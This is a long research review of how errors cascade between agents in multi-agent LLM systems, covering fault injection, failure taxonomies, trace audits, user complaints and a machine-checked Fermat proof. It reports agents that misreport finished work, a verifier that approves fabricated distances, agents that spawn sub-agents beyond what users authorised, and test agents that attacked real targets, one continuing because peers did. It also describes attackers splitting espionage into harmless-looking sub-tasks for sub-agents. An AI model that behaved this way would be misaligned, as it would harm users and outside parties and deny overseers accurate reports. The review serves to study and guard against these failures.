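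Stojanovska and colleagues suggest that agents need better ways to share evidence and resolve conflicts. For example, a sub-agent could return the publisher's page along with the year 2016, so the orchestrator could weigh that evidence against its memory. This would work only if the receiving agent used the evidence. In Hu and Ramachandran's test, even the larger models mostly ignored the evidence when no corrected note pointed to the answer.

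## Fault injection and comparisons of team structure

Researchers use fault injection to study how cascades develop. They insert a known error into a running system and follow what happens to it. In the Lisbon case, they could run the plan twice, once with the correct arrival date and once with 9 March changed to 8 March in the flight agent's report. If only the second trace contained a fifth hotel night and a false overspend, the wrong date would be the likely cause.

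Fault injection shows what happens after an error, but not how often such errors occur. The results also depend on which errors the researchers choose and where they insert them.

### Ways to measure a cascade

The simplest measure compares final outcomes. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, use a robustness score:

Robustness score = tasks solved with the fault / tasks solved without it

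A score of 60% means that the fault made the system fail four in ten of the tasks it could normally solve. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also measures the cascade radius, which is the number of later stages an error corrupts. The wrong date in the Lisbon case corrupted the hotel booking, the budget and the revised plan, so its radius was three.

Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026), in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, compare whole traces. They reduce each trace to a sequence of events, such as which agent acted, which tool it used and whether the tool worked, and ignore the wording. They then count the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one sequence into the other:

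Divergence = number of changes / length of the longer sequence

If the Lisbon plan took seven steps with the right date, and the wrong date only added a second hotel search, the divergence would be 1/8, or about 0.13. Models vary a little even without a fault. Mazhar and colleagues found an average divergence of 0.05 when they repeated fault-free runs of 20 tasks.

### Which errors agents notice

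Chen and colleagues inserted faults into a chain of arithmetic steps, where each step used the previous result. When a calculation tool failed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the calculation itself and recovered in all 30 runs. When an instruction was ambiguous, the model worked out the intended operation in 30% of runs. It never recovered from the other three faults, which were false information in its context, conflicting results from earlier steps, and acting before it had what it needed.

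Retrying did not help with these three faults, because the model repeated the step with the same bad input. The pattern was similar when the researchers presented the same sums as a loan application, although recovery from tool failures fell to 70%. Two other Claude models also recovered from every tool failure in the arithmetic chain, but almost never from the three hidden faults.

The cascade radius grew with the length of the chain, from an average of 0.93 with three stages to 4.67 with seven. This result is less informative than it looks because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, their design partly determines the growth. When a step adds five to the previous result, the number alone doesn't reveal an earlier error, so the error almost has to reach the end. For the three hidden faults, the radius was always the number of stages minus two. A single Claude agent simulated the whole chain,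 so no agent had to decide whether to trust another.

A much larger study, *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), did use separate agents. It disrupted messages between them as they worked on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration, software repair and office work. Some messages never arrived, and others arrived late, incomplete, corrupted or out of date. In the main experiment, 80.2% of the 15,882 faults ended in failure.

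Zhou and colleagues called a failure silent if the system carried on without any immediate sign of trouble. Of 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, but the share depended heavily on the fault:

| What happened to the message | Share of failures that were silent |
| :- | :- |
| Part of the content was missing | 76.2% |
| The content was corrupted | 26.3% |
| An outdated message arrived instead | 10.0% |
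| A request for work never arrived | 2.3% |
| Evidence never arrived, or missed its deadline | 0% |

A missing message tends to stop the next agent, but an incomplete one can look normal. In one run, the verifier accepted a message that had lost three required pieces of evidence. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence did not support the answer. Some of these silent failures might therefore have satisfied a user who wanted only the answer.

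Mazhar and colleagues show that a silent error can leave the trace almost unchanged. They took 32 GAIA tasks with attached files and altered what the agents extracted from the files, for example by swapping columns in a table or adding a watermark to an image. They compared 614 altered runs with clean runs of the same tasks.

| | Same answer as the clean run | Different answer |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Same path through the task | 4.5% | 15.3% |
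| Different path | 40.3% | 39.9% |

In one image task, the clean and altered runs used the same agents and tools in the same order, but the answer from the altered run was missing some fractions. In a spreadsheet task, stray symbols in the number cells increased the number of steps from three to nine but did not change the answer.

Errors that changed the answer but not the path also left token use almost unchanged, whereas successful detours typically used 1.5 times as many tokens. A harness that checks only for crashes, repeated attempts or high token use would therefore miss these silent errors and might stop some agents while they were recovering.

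These rates do not measure over-trust directly, because the errors came from files rather than from other agents' claims, and some of the alterations removed information that checking could not restore. The team included a fact-checking agent that compared claims with the attached files, but it may have seen the same altered content as the other agents.

### When an agent has orders to trust

Jia and colleagues tested 15 kinds of fault, including one called "blind trust". For this fault, they instructed one agent in its prompt to accept another agent's output without question, and then put errors in that output. They ran the test on three existing systems, each with GPT-5 and with the weaker DeepSeek-V3.

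MetaGPT, in which agents write software in a fixed sequence, and Camel, a pair of agents that shop online, solved none of the tasks they could normally solve. In the third system, Table-Critic, one agent answers questions about tables and a judge decides whether the answer needs correcting. Table-Critic kept 70.6% of its normal successes with DeepSeek-V3, but only 6.3% with GPT-5.

GPT-5 did worse as the judge because it usually followed the instruction and accepted the faulty reasoning, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored the instruction and challenged the reasoning. Ignoring the instruction helped here, but the same tendency would be a weakness in a verifier told to check everything.

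The experiment shows that one line in a prompt can disable a verifier, but not how readily agents trust each other without such an order. When the researchers instead replaced true statements with plausible false ones in MetaGPT, and gave no order to trust them, GPT-5 kept 45.3% of its normal successes and DeepSeek-V3 kept 23.3%. GPT-5, the more capable model, was better at catching errors when its instructions allowed it to, but it still failed on more than half the tasks.

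Jia and colleagues also conclude that loops of criticism and correction protect a system better than a fixed sequence does. When they inserted faults into plans, Table-Critic kept more than 89% of its successes with either model, while MetaGPT kept as little as 43.8%. But Table-Critic was answering questions about tables and MetaGPT was writing code, so the difference may come partly from the tasks.

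### A second route to the evidence

Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the same tasks to three team structures. In the "sequential" team, a worker gathers evidence and sends it to a verifier, which passes it to the agent that makes the final decision. In the "hierarchical" team, a supervisor receives the evidence directly from the worker. The "flat" team is the sequential team plus a second route that carries the worker's evidence straight to the final agent.

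Under faults, the flat team completed 53.0% of tasks, the sequential team 3.3%, and the hierarchical team 3.2%. The gap depends heavily on where the researchers put the faults. Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the worker's evidence message, which the second route duplicates. When a fault occurred before the worker had any evidence to send, the teams' success rates differed by less than one percentage point.

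The result therefore shows that a team with only one route for its evidence is fragile, but it is weak evidence on whether orchestrators are a good idea in general. Adding the second route also turned far more failed runs into successes (19% to 27%) than changing the model did (0.2% to 4.5%).

But the second route hardly reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of the sequential team's runs and 16.6% of the flat team's. The flat team had far fewer failures overall, so about half of them were silent. A designer who counted only total failures could miss this.

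The researchers then had the system check the evidence and fetch it again from its source if anything required was missing or inconsistent. The table shows how many of 18 runs succeeded with corrupted evidence, both when the system had no protection and when it had this check plus safeguards against lost and duplicate messages.

| Messages affected by the corruption | Sequential team | Flat team |
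| :- | :- | :- |
| The first evidence message | 0 without, 18 with | 18 without, 18 with |
| That message and any replacement | 0 without, 0 with | 18 without, 18 with |
| Every route to the final agent | 0 without, 0 with | 0 without, 0 with |

Detecting a problem was not enough if the replacement was also corrupted, and another copy of the bad evidence would not have helped. Fetching the evidence again only when a check failed used fewer resources than fetching it again every time. In runs without faults, this cut the sequential team's requests by about 15% without lowering its success rate.

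Chen and colleagues found a similar limit when they gave a model permission to correct errors. The model recovered from 67% of hidden faults when it also received the correct earlier value, but from only 8% when it did not, so most of its apparent skill at catching errors came from being given the correct value. This result fits the theoretical limit on reviewers that receive no new evidence.

Studies also use the same name for different structures. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared six systems on four kinds of task after making some agents faulty. The "hierarchical" structure lost the least performance, 5.5%, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for the two alternatives. In that structure, one agent directs two others that also talk to each other, so each can question the other's work, whereas in the version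 that Zhou and colleagues tested, one worker reports to one supervisor. Huang and colleagues also tried letting agents challenge each other's outputs and adding an inspector to review messages, which together recovered up to 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) tested how well groups of agents cope when some members send false or arbitrary messages, an ability known as Byzantine fault tolerance. Groups of language-model agents were more reliable than groups of traditional agents across a range of network layouts.

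### Five structures on the same tasks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a single agent would have done better than a team, which fault injection cannot show. It compares 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure, with the same tools and prompts for every structure. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and all are now at least a generation old.

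The four kinds of team differ in how their agents communicate. In the independent team, three agents work alone and a program joins their outputs. The central team has an orchestrator that assigns work to three sub-agents and combines the results. In the debate team, the agents discuss the task with each other. The hybrid team has both an orchestrator and some direct discussion between agents.

| Structure | Tasks solved | Average turns | Error amplification in traces | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
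| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Central | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Debate | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The figures most often quoted from this study are 17.2 and 4.4, usually as evidence that independent agents multiply errors 17-fold and that an orchestrator limits this effect. The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, so 17.2 cannot be the ratio of a team's wrong answers to the single agent's.

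The numbers are estimates, based on the tokens in the traces, of how much extra work coordination failures between agents cause. They are hard to interpret for the independent team, whose agents never exchange messages and had no coordination failures by the researchers' own count. Once the analysis accounted for other features, such as efficiency, the numbers also did not help predict which systems would succeed.

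The failure rate is the more useful measure. Kim and colleagues report that it was about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for a single agent. The average success rates imply slightly smaller ratios, shown in the last column of the table.

The independent team also could not have caught any errors, because the program that joined its outputs did not compare them or take a vote. Its poor results show the harm of having no check, but not how often an orchestrator skips a check it could have made. The central team reduced some errors. Its agents lost track of earlier information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. But an orchestrator also plans and divides the work, so checking may not explain all the improvement.

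#### Planning and finance

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The table compares a single agent with the central team.

| Task set | Single agent | Central team | Relative change |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
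| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

In the planning tasks, an agent must craft an object in the video game Minecraft by taking steps in the right order. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent, from 39% worse for the hybrid team to 70% worse for the independent one. To make a stone wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. The central team assigned the recipe to one sub-agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe took a moment and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third sub-agent had anything useful to do.

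The financial questions were easier to divide. One sub-agent could study news and regulation, another company filings, and a third the effects on operations. Each part made sense on its own, and the orchestrator could compare the findings.

Neither result is much evidence about trust. The planning teams did worse mainly because they split up work that belonged together and used their limited token budget on messages. Kim and colleagues state that every structure had the same token budget, but their settings allowed a single agent 10 steps and the three sub-agents in a central team up to 45 in total. The extra steps could help explain the finance teams' gain, but not the planning teams' losses.

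#### A threshold of 45%

Kim and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents tends not to help once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. The planning, finance and software repair results fit this rule. The command-line results fit less well, since a single agent solved only 34.4% of those tasks and the central team still did worse.

The statistical support is also weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The rule depends on an interaction between the single agent's success rate and the number of agents. That interaction is significant in the basic analysis (p = 0.004), but not after correcting for the data coming from only six task sets (p = 0.105). The paper's predictive model chose the best structure for 87% of the combinations held back for testing. But for three newer models, it predicted that the hybrid team would do best, and a different team did each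 time.

### When not to delegate

These results support the view that avoiding sub-agents is often the best safeguard against their errors. A single agent keeps the evidence in its own context, so it doesn't have to rely on a sub-agent's report, and it avoids the overhead of handoffs. Kim and colleagues cite *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, a 2025 essay by the AI company Cognition that makes this case, and work by Gao and colleagues in which the benefits of teams shrank as models improved. Further support comes from the experiments on looking up recent facts, where single agents usually beat delegated searches, and from Anthropic's October 2026 advice to consider replacing sub-agents with one agent that loads instructions as it needs them.

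Giving the whole task to a single agent removes the handoffs, but errors can still cascade. In the arithmetic chain that Chen and colleagues tested, a single agent carried its own early error through to the end. A single agent can also read a damaged file or trust an earlier conclusion that it should have revised, so it still needs environment checks.

On other tasks, teams clearly outperform single agents. Central teams in the finance tests solved almost twice as many problems as single agents. In the audits of file reviews, agents that had to delegate also found more of the planted defects. Better models have not removed the advantage. When Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on web research, the best team beat the single agent by 3 percentage points with GPT-5.2 and by 14 with each of two Gemini 3.0 models. Choosing the best of four teams after seeing the results inflates the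 advantage somewhat, but probably does not explain a gap of 14 points.

The two sides mostly describe different kinds of work. Delegation helps when the parts are separate and there is too much material for one agent to cover well, but it tends to hurt when each step depends on the last. The Lisbon plan contains both kinds of work. A sub-agent can look up the visa rules, because nothing else affects them. The hotel dates depend on the flight, so it would make sense for one agent to book both. That agent could still misread the arrival date, but it would have the airline page in its context when it chose the hotel dates.

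## Failed runs read step by step, and reports from deployed systems

In fault injection, researchers choose which error to introduce. They read traces of failed runs to find out which errors agents make on their own. People who use agents at work report other failures, usually in less detail but from real tasks.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a list of failures that later studies have built on. Six experts first read about 150 traces from five open-source systems and noted whatever went wrong, without using fixed categories. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. Three annotators then labelled the same small batches independently, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the failure definitions until they agreed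 closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.88).

OpenAI's o1 model applied the finished list to 1,642 traces from seven systems, whose tasks included programming, mathematics and general assistance. On traces that experts had also labelled, o1 found 77% of the failures they had marked, and 83% of its own labels were correct. The latest version of the paper gives these shares:

| Category | Failure | Share |
| :- | :- | :- |
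| System design | Ignoring a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Stepping outside an assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Between agents | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Not asking about unclear information | 6.8% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information that others need | 0.85% |
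| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Verification | Ending too early | 6.2% |
| | Missing or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | 9.1% |

The shares add up to 100%, so they describe the mix of failures, not the proportion of runs in which each occurred. Missing and incorrect verification together make up 17.3% of failures. That figure includes poor checks of the final output as well as poor checks of one agent's work by another, so it is not a rate of unchecked delegation.

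ChatDev's agents play the roles in a software company, including a reviewer and a tester. In one example of incomplete verification, they produced a chess program that compiled but had bugs when it ran, because none of them had tested it against the rules of chess. Cemri and colleagues found that many verifiers looked only for superficial problems, such as leftover "to do" comments, even when their prompts asked for a thorough check.

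In another run, a supervisor tried to log in to a phone service through a specialised agent. That agent had the required username format but did not pass it on, and the supervisor did not ask for it. The login attempts kept failing until the task failed.

The closest match to under-trust on the list is ignoring another agent's input, at 1.9%. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a newer and larger collection, sorts 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed categories. Sycophancy and refusal to revise a position are among the rarest, which suggests that open deference is rare as well. But an orchestrator that accepts a wrong report usually just moves on to the next step. Its messages may not look deferential, so a reader may label the run by a later symptom instead.

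MAST is also based on systems with a shared orchestrator and workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends MAST's list of failures to agents that keep private information. It adds failures such as "delegation without integration", which it matches to MAST's category of ignored input.

### Finding the agent and the step

A MAST label describes a symptom but doesn't identify the agent or step that caused it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) addresses that gap with Who&When, a corpus of 184 failed runs on questions from GAIA and a similar test, AssistantBench. Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs four specialised agents, produced 58 of the runs. The other 126 come from teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled to suit each question.

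Three experts marked the decisive error in every run, defined as the earliest mistaken action whose correction alone would have turned the failure into a success. They judged this by reading the logs. Labeling took them 84 hours in total, and before discussion they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

Language models did much worse on the task. The best results were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. The models included OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which are now old, so current ones may do better. Still, if a system keeps a record of each sub-agent's past errors and uses a model that assigns blame wrongly about half the time, the orchestrator will learn to distrust the wrong sub-agents.

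*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that a text search found 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs had crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator. In 25 of them, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Who&When's human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of those 25 failures. Those agents may have made real mistakes earlier, but treating the final answer as the team's own would misrepresent what happened.

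### Evidence that agents had but did not use

The same study, published in November 2026 by four researchers at Villanova University, traces errors through 95 failed runs, 88 from Who&When and 7 from the MAST collection. A separate instance of Claude read each trace in full and identified the earliest error that led to the final failure. It then recorded how the error spread, whether anything in the trace contradicted it, and how the agents responded.

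In the Who&When runs, the median error came 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible much later. In a 30-step run, that would put the error at about step 5 and the visible failure about 20 steps later. In 37 of the 88 runs, the error came before the step that human experts had marked as decisive. Usually a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption, and the agent only acted on it at the decisive step.

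The largest group of failures, 40 of the 95, began when an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information. Another 25 began with a fabrication, such as a made-up fact or a lookup that never took place. Ten, all from CaptainAgent teams, began with a brief in which the manager garbled the question or substituted a different one. The team could then do careful work on the wrong problem, as the hotel agent did in the Lisbon case.

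In 68 runs (72%), something in the trace contradicted the error before the failure became visible. In 32 of these, that evidence was already in the trace when the error entered.

| What happened to the contradicting evidence | Runs |
| :- | :- |
| An agent received it but never mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent acknowledged it and carried on unchanged | 19 |
| An agent acted on it | 7 |
| No agent saw it | 1 |
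| The trace contained no such evidence | 27 |

The first two rows add up to 60 runs, or 88% of those with contradicting evidence. Orchestrators often cannot inspect a sub-agent's work, but in these runs an agent already had the evidence in its input. The study does not distinguish agents that trusted another agent too much from agents that stuck to their own mistake.

#### A verifier that approved simulated distances

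In one of the 19 runs where an agent acknowledged the evidence, a team was gathering information about gyms, including their distances. The verifier noted that the distances were "simulated", which presumably means that an agent had generated them instead of looking them up. It then reported the gyms as verified.

The verifier had found the problem but still approved the distances, so better detection would not have helped. The finding needed to affect the verdict. For example, the harness could block any distance without a source from being stored, or the verifier's instructions could make simulated values grounds for rejection. An orchestrator that read only the word "verified" would have had more reason to trust the distances than if there had been no verifier.

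The label "incorrect verification" fits 44 of the 95 runs, but those runs needed different checks. In 16 runs the original error was a fabrication, so the verifier should have asked for the source. In another 16 it was a wrong decision, which a verifier working from the same inputs could repeat. In six, a bad handoff had changed the task, so the verifier should have compared the work with the user's request. The rest began with misread observations or defective briefs.

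#### Warnings that changed little

An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%). In 17 of these, the warning came from the agent that had made the error or from its orchestrator. Only three warnings came from another agent. In 14 further runs, an agent expressed doubt, for example by writing "please verify", but no other agent followed up.

Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, mostly by retrying or changing the plan. None of the responses fully removed the wrong information, and only four removed part of it. Magentic-One's orchestrator keeps a record of progress and often detected that the team was stuck in a loop. It then typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form.

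For each run, the annotator also judged which safeguards could have exposed the error. An independent judge that reads the evidence the worker ignored could have done so in 74% of runs, a fixed statement of the task in 67%, and a fresh check of the environment in 43%. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs, mainly because the fault was often in the plan or the brief, which the agent would have followed again. These are the annotator's judgements, and the safeguards were not tested. Exposing an error also doesn't guarantee that it will be stopped, since the gym verifier saw the problem and still approved the result.

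#### How far the figures reach

Claude did all the annotation, and the researchers report no measure of agreement with human annotators. When they compared its results with the experts' labels in Who&When, the two were within one step of each other in 59% of runs. The comparison is loose because the earliest error and the decisive error can be different steps. It also doesn't test the judgements about evidence. The evidence may have looked more decisive to a reader who already knew the run had failed.

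The choice of runs matters even more. Suppose 100 runs each contain an early error, and the agents correct 90 of them. A researcher who reads only the ten failed runs will find that no correction worked. The finding that no response removed the error is therefore weak evidence of how often agents recover. Agents in successful runs may also have regularly used the kind of evidence that agents in the failed runs ignored.

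The systems are also old. The CaptainAgent teams ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and MAST relies mainly on models of that generation. The audits of file reviews found misleading reports from much newer models, though, so the problem has not disappeared. The tasks were questions and programming exercises in closed test environments, and no run changed a system that other people use, so researchers could not observe what happens when an agent books, pays for or deletes something because of a wrong report.

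### What users complain about

Reports from deployed systems mix two kinds of failure, one in which an orchestrator accepts a sub-agent's false report without checking it, and one in which an agent tells its user that it has finished work it never did. Public complaints mostly describe the second, since users read what an agent tells them but rarely see the messages between agents.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) analysed 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI tools. They looked for cases where an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect, and excluded complaints that a model lacked the ability to do the task. A language model sorted 6,623 such cases into 23 categories.

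The most common complaint was that an agent kept running without making progress (15.4%). The next most common complaints were about agents ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from the agreed course (11.5%) and misreporting what they had done (10.3%). In one post, an agent claimed to have updated 15 files, but the user later found one unchanged.

Only 42 cases (0.6%) concerned sub-agents. In these, the agent went beyond what the user had authorised, for instance by starting unnecessary sub-agents or giving them too many permissions. The list has no category for an orchestrator that believes a sub-agent's false report. A user would probably describe such a failure as one more false report from "the agent".

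The 0.6% also cannot be used to estimate how often these failures happen. When Mittal and colleagues showed descriptions of failures to 73 experienced users, the share who had experienced each failure was almost uncorrelated with its share of the Reddit complaints (0.03). Excessive praise or apology made up only 1.3% of complaints, yet 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it.

Users also tended to rate the failures they considered more serious as harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). Unauthorised delegation was among the failures they rated as both serious and hard to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each failure, and some were imagining a failure they had never experienced, so the ranking is rough. But it suggests another reason delegation failures might be missing from public complaints.

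Several participants described what they now do differently. One, who had discarded an agent's changes because they went beyond the request, now inspects code changes before saving them instead of relying on the agent's summary. An orchestrator with file access could check a sub-agent's changes the same way.

### Eight successful reports and an outdated record

*What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files*, a user's account, shows both relationships on the same night. The user sent out eight agents in parallel, each to convert a different code repository to the same file format. All eight finished and reported success. But none had updated the project's shared tracking document to reflect all eight results, because each had carefully left the others' work alone.

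The project's shared record was wrong, even though every agent's report could be true. Updating the record was nobody's task, so checking each agent against its own brief would have found nothing wrong. The user found the gap by reading the reports together. This is the "task verification gap" that Reid and colleagues describe. An orchestrator could close it by giving one agent the job of reconciling the results.

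The other failure was between the user and a single agent. The agent had moved bookmarks from a folder of notes into one table and deleted 474 files. The user checked this with some care and found that the number of deletions matched the report, the four retained files they opened were intact, and about eight table rows agreed with their source notes.

All the checks passed, but the table was missing 196 links. The conversion had taken only the first link from each note, and 90 notes contained more than one. A separately written program found the missing links that night, which brought the table from 723 rows to 919. The user could recover them because the version history still held the deleted files.

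The rows that the user checked all came from notes with a single link, where the method worked. No sample of rows could have revealed the missing links, because they had no rows in the table. Sampling the notes would have worked better. If each of the original 723 rows came from a different note, about 12% of those notes had lost a link, and a random sample of eight would have included at least one of them about 65% of the time. Comparing every link in the notes with the table would have found all the missing links.

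This is a single account, and the user wrote it because something had gone wrong, so it cannot be used to estimate how often such losses occur. It shows that a person who distrusts a report can still choose checks that cannot detect the error.

### Incidents that involved many agents

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, August 2026), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reviews three prominent cases. In two of them, agents undergoing security tests coordinated in ways their developers had not intended and acted against real targets outside the test. A group of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and a group running Anthropic's Mythos 5 put pressure on the maintainer of an open-source project. In the third, a hacking group divided an espionage campaign into harmless-looking parts and gave them to Claude sub-agents.

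These incidents mainly concern unwanted cooperation and misuse, not orchestrators that failed to check a result, but they contain some evidence about deference. One OpenAI agent reasoned that it should continue the attack because its peers were doing so, although their behaviour did not show that the attack was permitted.

Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training models to work as sub-agents under an orchestrator played an important part in this deference. This supports the hypothesis that training can encourage over-trust, and it comes from the company that did the training, but it is an explanation given after the fact. A controlled test would compare otherwise identical models with and without the sub-agent training.

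The agents' influence on each other is also hard to measure. Anderson notes that an agent would probably not have found the others' messages unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have reinforced a decision it had largely made. OpenAI had switched off some monitoring for these tests and used models with weakened safeguards against cyberattacks, so ordinary deployments may differ.

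In the espionage case, the sub-agents' limited view helped the attackers, because each sub-agent received a task that looked acceptable by itself and only the combination was harmful. The hotel agent in the Lisbon case had a similarly limited view. A sub-agent that checks only its own instructions cannot detect either kind of fault.

### Dozens of agents under a proof checker

Large teams of agents can also build on each other's work for days without an early mistake ruining the result. The clearest example is the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which a team of Claude agents wrote in 11 days in August 2026. According to Anthropic, dozens of agents took part, and the proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing such proofs.

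Without checking, even a 0.1% error rate on each of the project's 29,500 parts would have left about a one in 7 trillion chance that every part was correct. The agents could succeed because Lean rejects any proof with a faulty step, no matter how confident the agent that wrote it was.

The work ran on Prove2Me, a platform whose builders include members of DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia University. An agent posted the statement of a theorem to a shared graph, and other agents usually checked that the statement was true before anyone worked on it. An agent could then write a proof that relied on other statements in the graph. Lean checked that the theorem followed from those statements, but the theorem counted as fully proved only once they were proved too.

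The checker did not solve every coordination problem. Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively, although they produced Lean code that makes up about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, where the graph showed every agent what work remained. The eight agents in the file-conversion case had no record that updated automatically.

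#### What Lean could not check

Lean can check whether a proof establishes a statement, but not whether it is the statement the project needs. Agents can waste days trying to prove a false statement. The agents therefore had to judge each other's statements, and the familiar problems recurred in those judgments.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a false lemma that passed one review on the last day. A different agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first reviewer had argued about but not calculated. That evening, another agent objected to a second lemma that Claude had approved. Claude rechecked its argument, found two mistakes and decided to post a correction.

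Earlier in the week, a Claude agent became confused about a number and wrote that it would "just trust" a colleague's value. It then confirmed the value by working it out another way. In these cases the agents used objections well and did not simply defer or refuse to listen. But Claude chose most of the published excerpts itself, and they don't show how often a false statement got through review.

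The team also had the proof checked again after the platform's final "Proved". Prove2Me had checked the theorems one at a time, so a separate program had to recompile the whole proof from its source and confirm that no theorem depended on itself through a chain of others. Otherwise, two false statements could each appear to be proved by relying on the other. When a team member asked whether the theorem was done, a Claude agent explained that the separate program's check was still to come. The proof later passed.

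#### Work without a proof checker

In a smaller project on the same platform, agents running on three personal subscriptions took three days to produce a checked proof of Vinogradov's theorem on sums of three primes. Such results show that large numbers of agents can work productively when a program tests every contribution exactly. They do not show that the agents had become good at judging each other's reliability, because most of the work did not require it.

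They also do not show how much the checker contributed. Anthropic does not describe a comparison run without Lean or report how many faulty proofs Lean rejected. Without a checker, it would also have been hard to tell whether the agents had succeeded, since mathematicians needed months to verify the original proof by hand.

Outside mathematics, software tests come closest to Lean, but the chess program shows that passing a test can mean little if the test leaves out what matters. In the Lisbon case, no program could certify that the hotel suits the traveller. Such judgements are more like the Fermat project's statements than its proofs, and a single reviewer of those statements sometimes approved something false.

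## Trials of checking delegated results in planning pipelines

Most planning pipelines have no checker as exact as Lean. Their designers have to decide what to compare each result with, who compares them, and what happens when a result fails.

### Four kinds of check

An acceptance test is a condition the planner attaches to a sub-task before work starts. A verifier model judges the finished result. In voting, several agents do the same sub-task and the system compares their answers. The table compares these three methods with environment checks.

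| Kind of check | In the Lisbon case | What it can catch | What it can miss |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Acceptance test | Require a plausible flight time | Results that break a stated condition | Problems the planner did not foresee |
| Verifier model | Have a second model read the flight report | Gaps, contradictions and vague claims | False claims that look complete |
| Voting | Send three agents to look up the flight | A slip that only one agent makes | Mistakes that the agents share |
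| Environment check | Open the booking record | False reports about the world | Accurate results that the user did not want |

Designers can combine these methods. The planning framework *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) instructs its orchestrator to send out a verifier before finishing. The verifier must confirm the answer with its own searches, so it brings in new evidence instead of only rereading the report.

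*Work Agents* (2026) argues that the right evidence depends on the property being checked. For example, an airline timetable shows when a flight lands, but not whether the airline has issued the ticket. An agent that is unsure whether an action worked should check the current state before trying again, or it may book two rooms. If the plan changes, the agent has to recheck any results that the change affects, even if they passed before.

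### Acceptance tests written by the planner

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed trial of acceptance tests. In its system, VeriMAP, the planner divides a task into sub-tasks and maps which ones need the results of others. It writes an instruction for each sub-task and names every input and output, so that a value such as a date keeps the same name wherever an agent uses it.

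The planner also writes one or more checks for each sub-task. Some are short Python programs that test whether a result has the right format or satisfies a condition. Others are written instructions for a verifier agent, which suit results such as summaries that a program cannot easily judge.

The agent doing a sub-task receives its instruction and the earlier results it needs, but not the original task. When it returns a result, the system runs all the checks and rejects the result if any of them fail. The agent then gets the error message or the verifier's explanation and tries again. After three failed attempts, the planner gets a record of what went wrong and writes a new plan, which starts from the beginning. By default, the system gives up after five rounds.

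#### A check for the Lisbon flight

In the Lisbon case, the planner could ask the flight agent for full departure and arrival times, including time zones, and attach this check (in simplified code):

```
flight_time = arrival - departure
assert 5 hours <= flight_time <= 24 hours
```

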